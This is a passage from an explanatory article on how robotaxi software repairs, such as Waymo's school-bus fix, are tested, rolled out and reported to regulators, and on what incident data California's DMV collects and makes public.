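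Passing one replay could also mean that the engineers have fixed only that scene. They need to vary it, with the bus on a wider road, in low sun, or with only one stop arm working. The Straits Times reports that one of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. A repair that handles an interruption of exactly that length might fail if the interruption lasts two seconds longer.

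Testing with real buses helps with details that a simulator may get wrong. Waymo has been working with Austin's school district on such tests to understand the buses' lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet. The tests should include parked buses with no signals on, because software that never drives past a bus would succeed in every other test but block the street.

The next step is a staged release, in which a few cars get the new software first. This will catch a frequent mistake quickly but not a rare one. If a fleet meets 5,000 stopped buses a week and 5% of its cars have the update, those cars meet 250. That is enough to rule out a violation rate of 1 in 50 within a week, since doing so takes about 150 encounters without a violation. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 12 weeks, and by then the company may well have replaced the software again.

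Other changes in the same update also make the violation count harder to interpret. According to NHTSA's copy of the recall report, Waymo's November 2025 release combined the repair with other improvements to how its cars behaved around school buses. That was sensible for safety, but if violations fell afterwards, nobody could tell from the count which change was responsible. If one of the improvements caused a new problem, people would blame the repair.

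Finally, somebody should go back to the place where the violation happened, at the same time of day, to test the repair on the real street, including anything the simulator left out. A good result there can be misleading, because a company can solve the problem at one junction by changing the map there. We don't know, for example, whether Tesla's remedy in Joppa helped at any other junction. Inspectors should therefore also visit similar places that the company hasn't been told about, to see whether the repair works there too.

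So far, companies have mostly judged their own repairs. NHTSA opened its inquiry into Waymo's school bus fix almost a year after the company finished installing it. In the meantime, another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, and the NTSB is examining the incident, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

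California's freeway ban reverses the order, because Waymo must satisfy the DMV before its cars can return to freeways. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV as requiring "effective corrective actions" but gives no details of how Waymo should demonstrate them. Waymo has good reason to be impatient. Koopman told The New York Times that robotaxis need freeways to serve airports, which make up "a huge fraction of the value" available to them. The DMV would be in a stronger position if it published its test beforehand, including how many closures the cars must pass, how varied they must be, and how many failures it will accept.

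### What California collects and what the public sees

California's 2026 rules already require a company to send the DMV each police notice on a standard electronic template. The DMV's memo on notices refers companies to a second memo for the template and doesn't list the template's fields. The information an officer must write on the notice covers three of the ten fields in the table. The DMV can demand much of the rest afterwards, but it has to choose which incidents to follow up without the information that would help it choose.

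Changing the template would be an easy way to improve the records. The company already fills in a form, and it knows the software version and whether a remote worker gave advice. The DMV could require both details, along with a promise to keep the sensor log until the DMV closes the case. The company could report the cause and the fix later, within, say, 30 days.

Very little of this information reaches the public. News coverage still gives no count of California's police notices, and The Wall Street Journal had to file an open-records request to learn about Waymo's parking tickets in Austin. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA marked both the total number of incidents and the number reported by the manufacturer as confidential in its latest school bus inquiry. The public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA about the car that struck a child in Santa Monica has blank space in place of some answers.

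Companies have good reasons to keep some of this data private. A time and a GPS position can reveal where a passenger lives or which clinic they visited, and video from a school bus stop shows children. A rendering of the software's planned path and the predicted movements of everyone else might help a competitor. Publishing the exact location of every parking ticket would also show companies where officers patrol.

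None of this justifies hiding the totals. A rival can't copy Waymo's software from the number of school buses its cars have passed. The number of encounters is more sensitive, because it gives some idea of how busy the fleet is in each city, but California already makes companies report their mileage to the DMV. Companies may also fear that people will misread a raw count, as they do with crash counts, but they can address this by publishing the number of encounters next to it.

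The NTSB's report on Oltorf Street shows how much can be made public without harm. It gives the street, the time, the question the software sent to a remote assistant, the answer, and what all six vehicles did. The Waymo had no passengers to identify. The report reveals almost nothing about how the driving software works, but another robotaxi company could quickly use it to check whether its own cars would accept the same wrong answer. A School Bus Fleet article says that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote assistance. That use is harder to examine when most such exchanges stay in company files.

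One workable arrangement would be to keep two versions of each record. The regulator would hold the full version, including the video and the log. The public version would list the alleged rule violation, the month, the neighbourhood, the software version, whether there was remote advice, the outcome of any contest, the cause and the fix. A company that wanted to redact any of these fields would have to justify each redaction, and the regulator would decide whether to allow it. The regulator might have to give a less precise location for a rare incident in a small neighbourhood, since a local newspaper could otherwise work out who was in the car.
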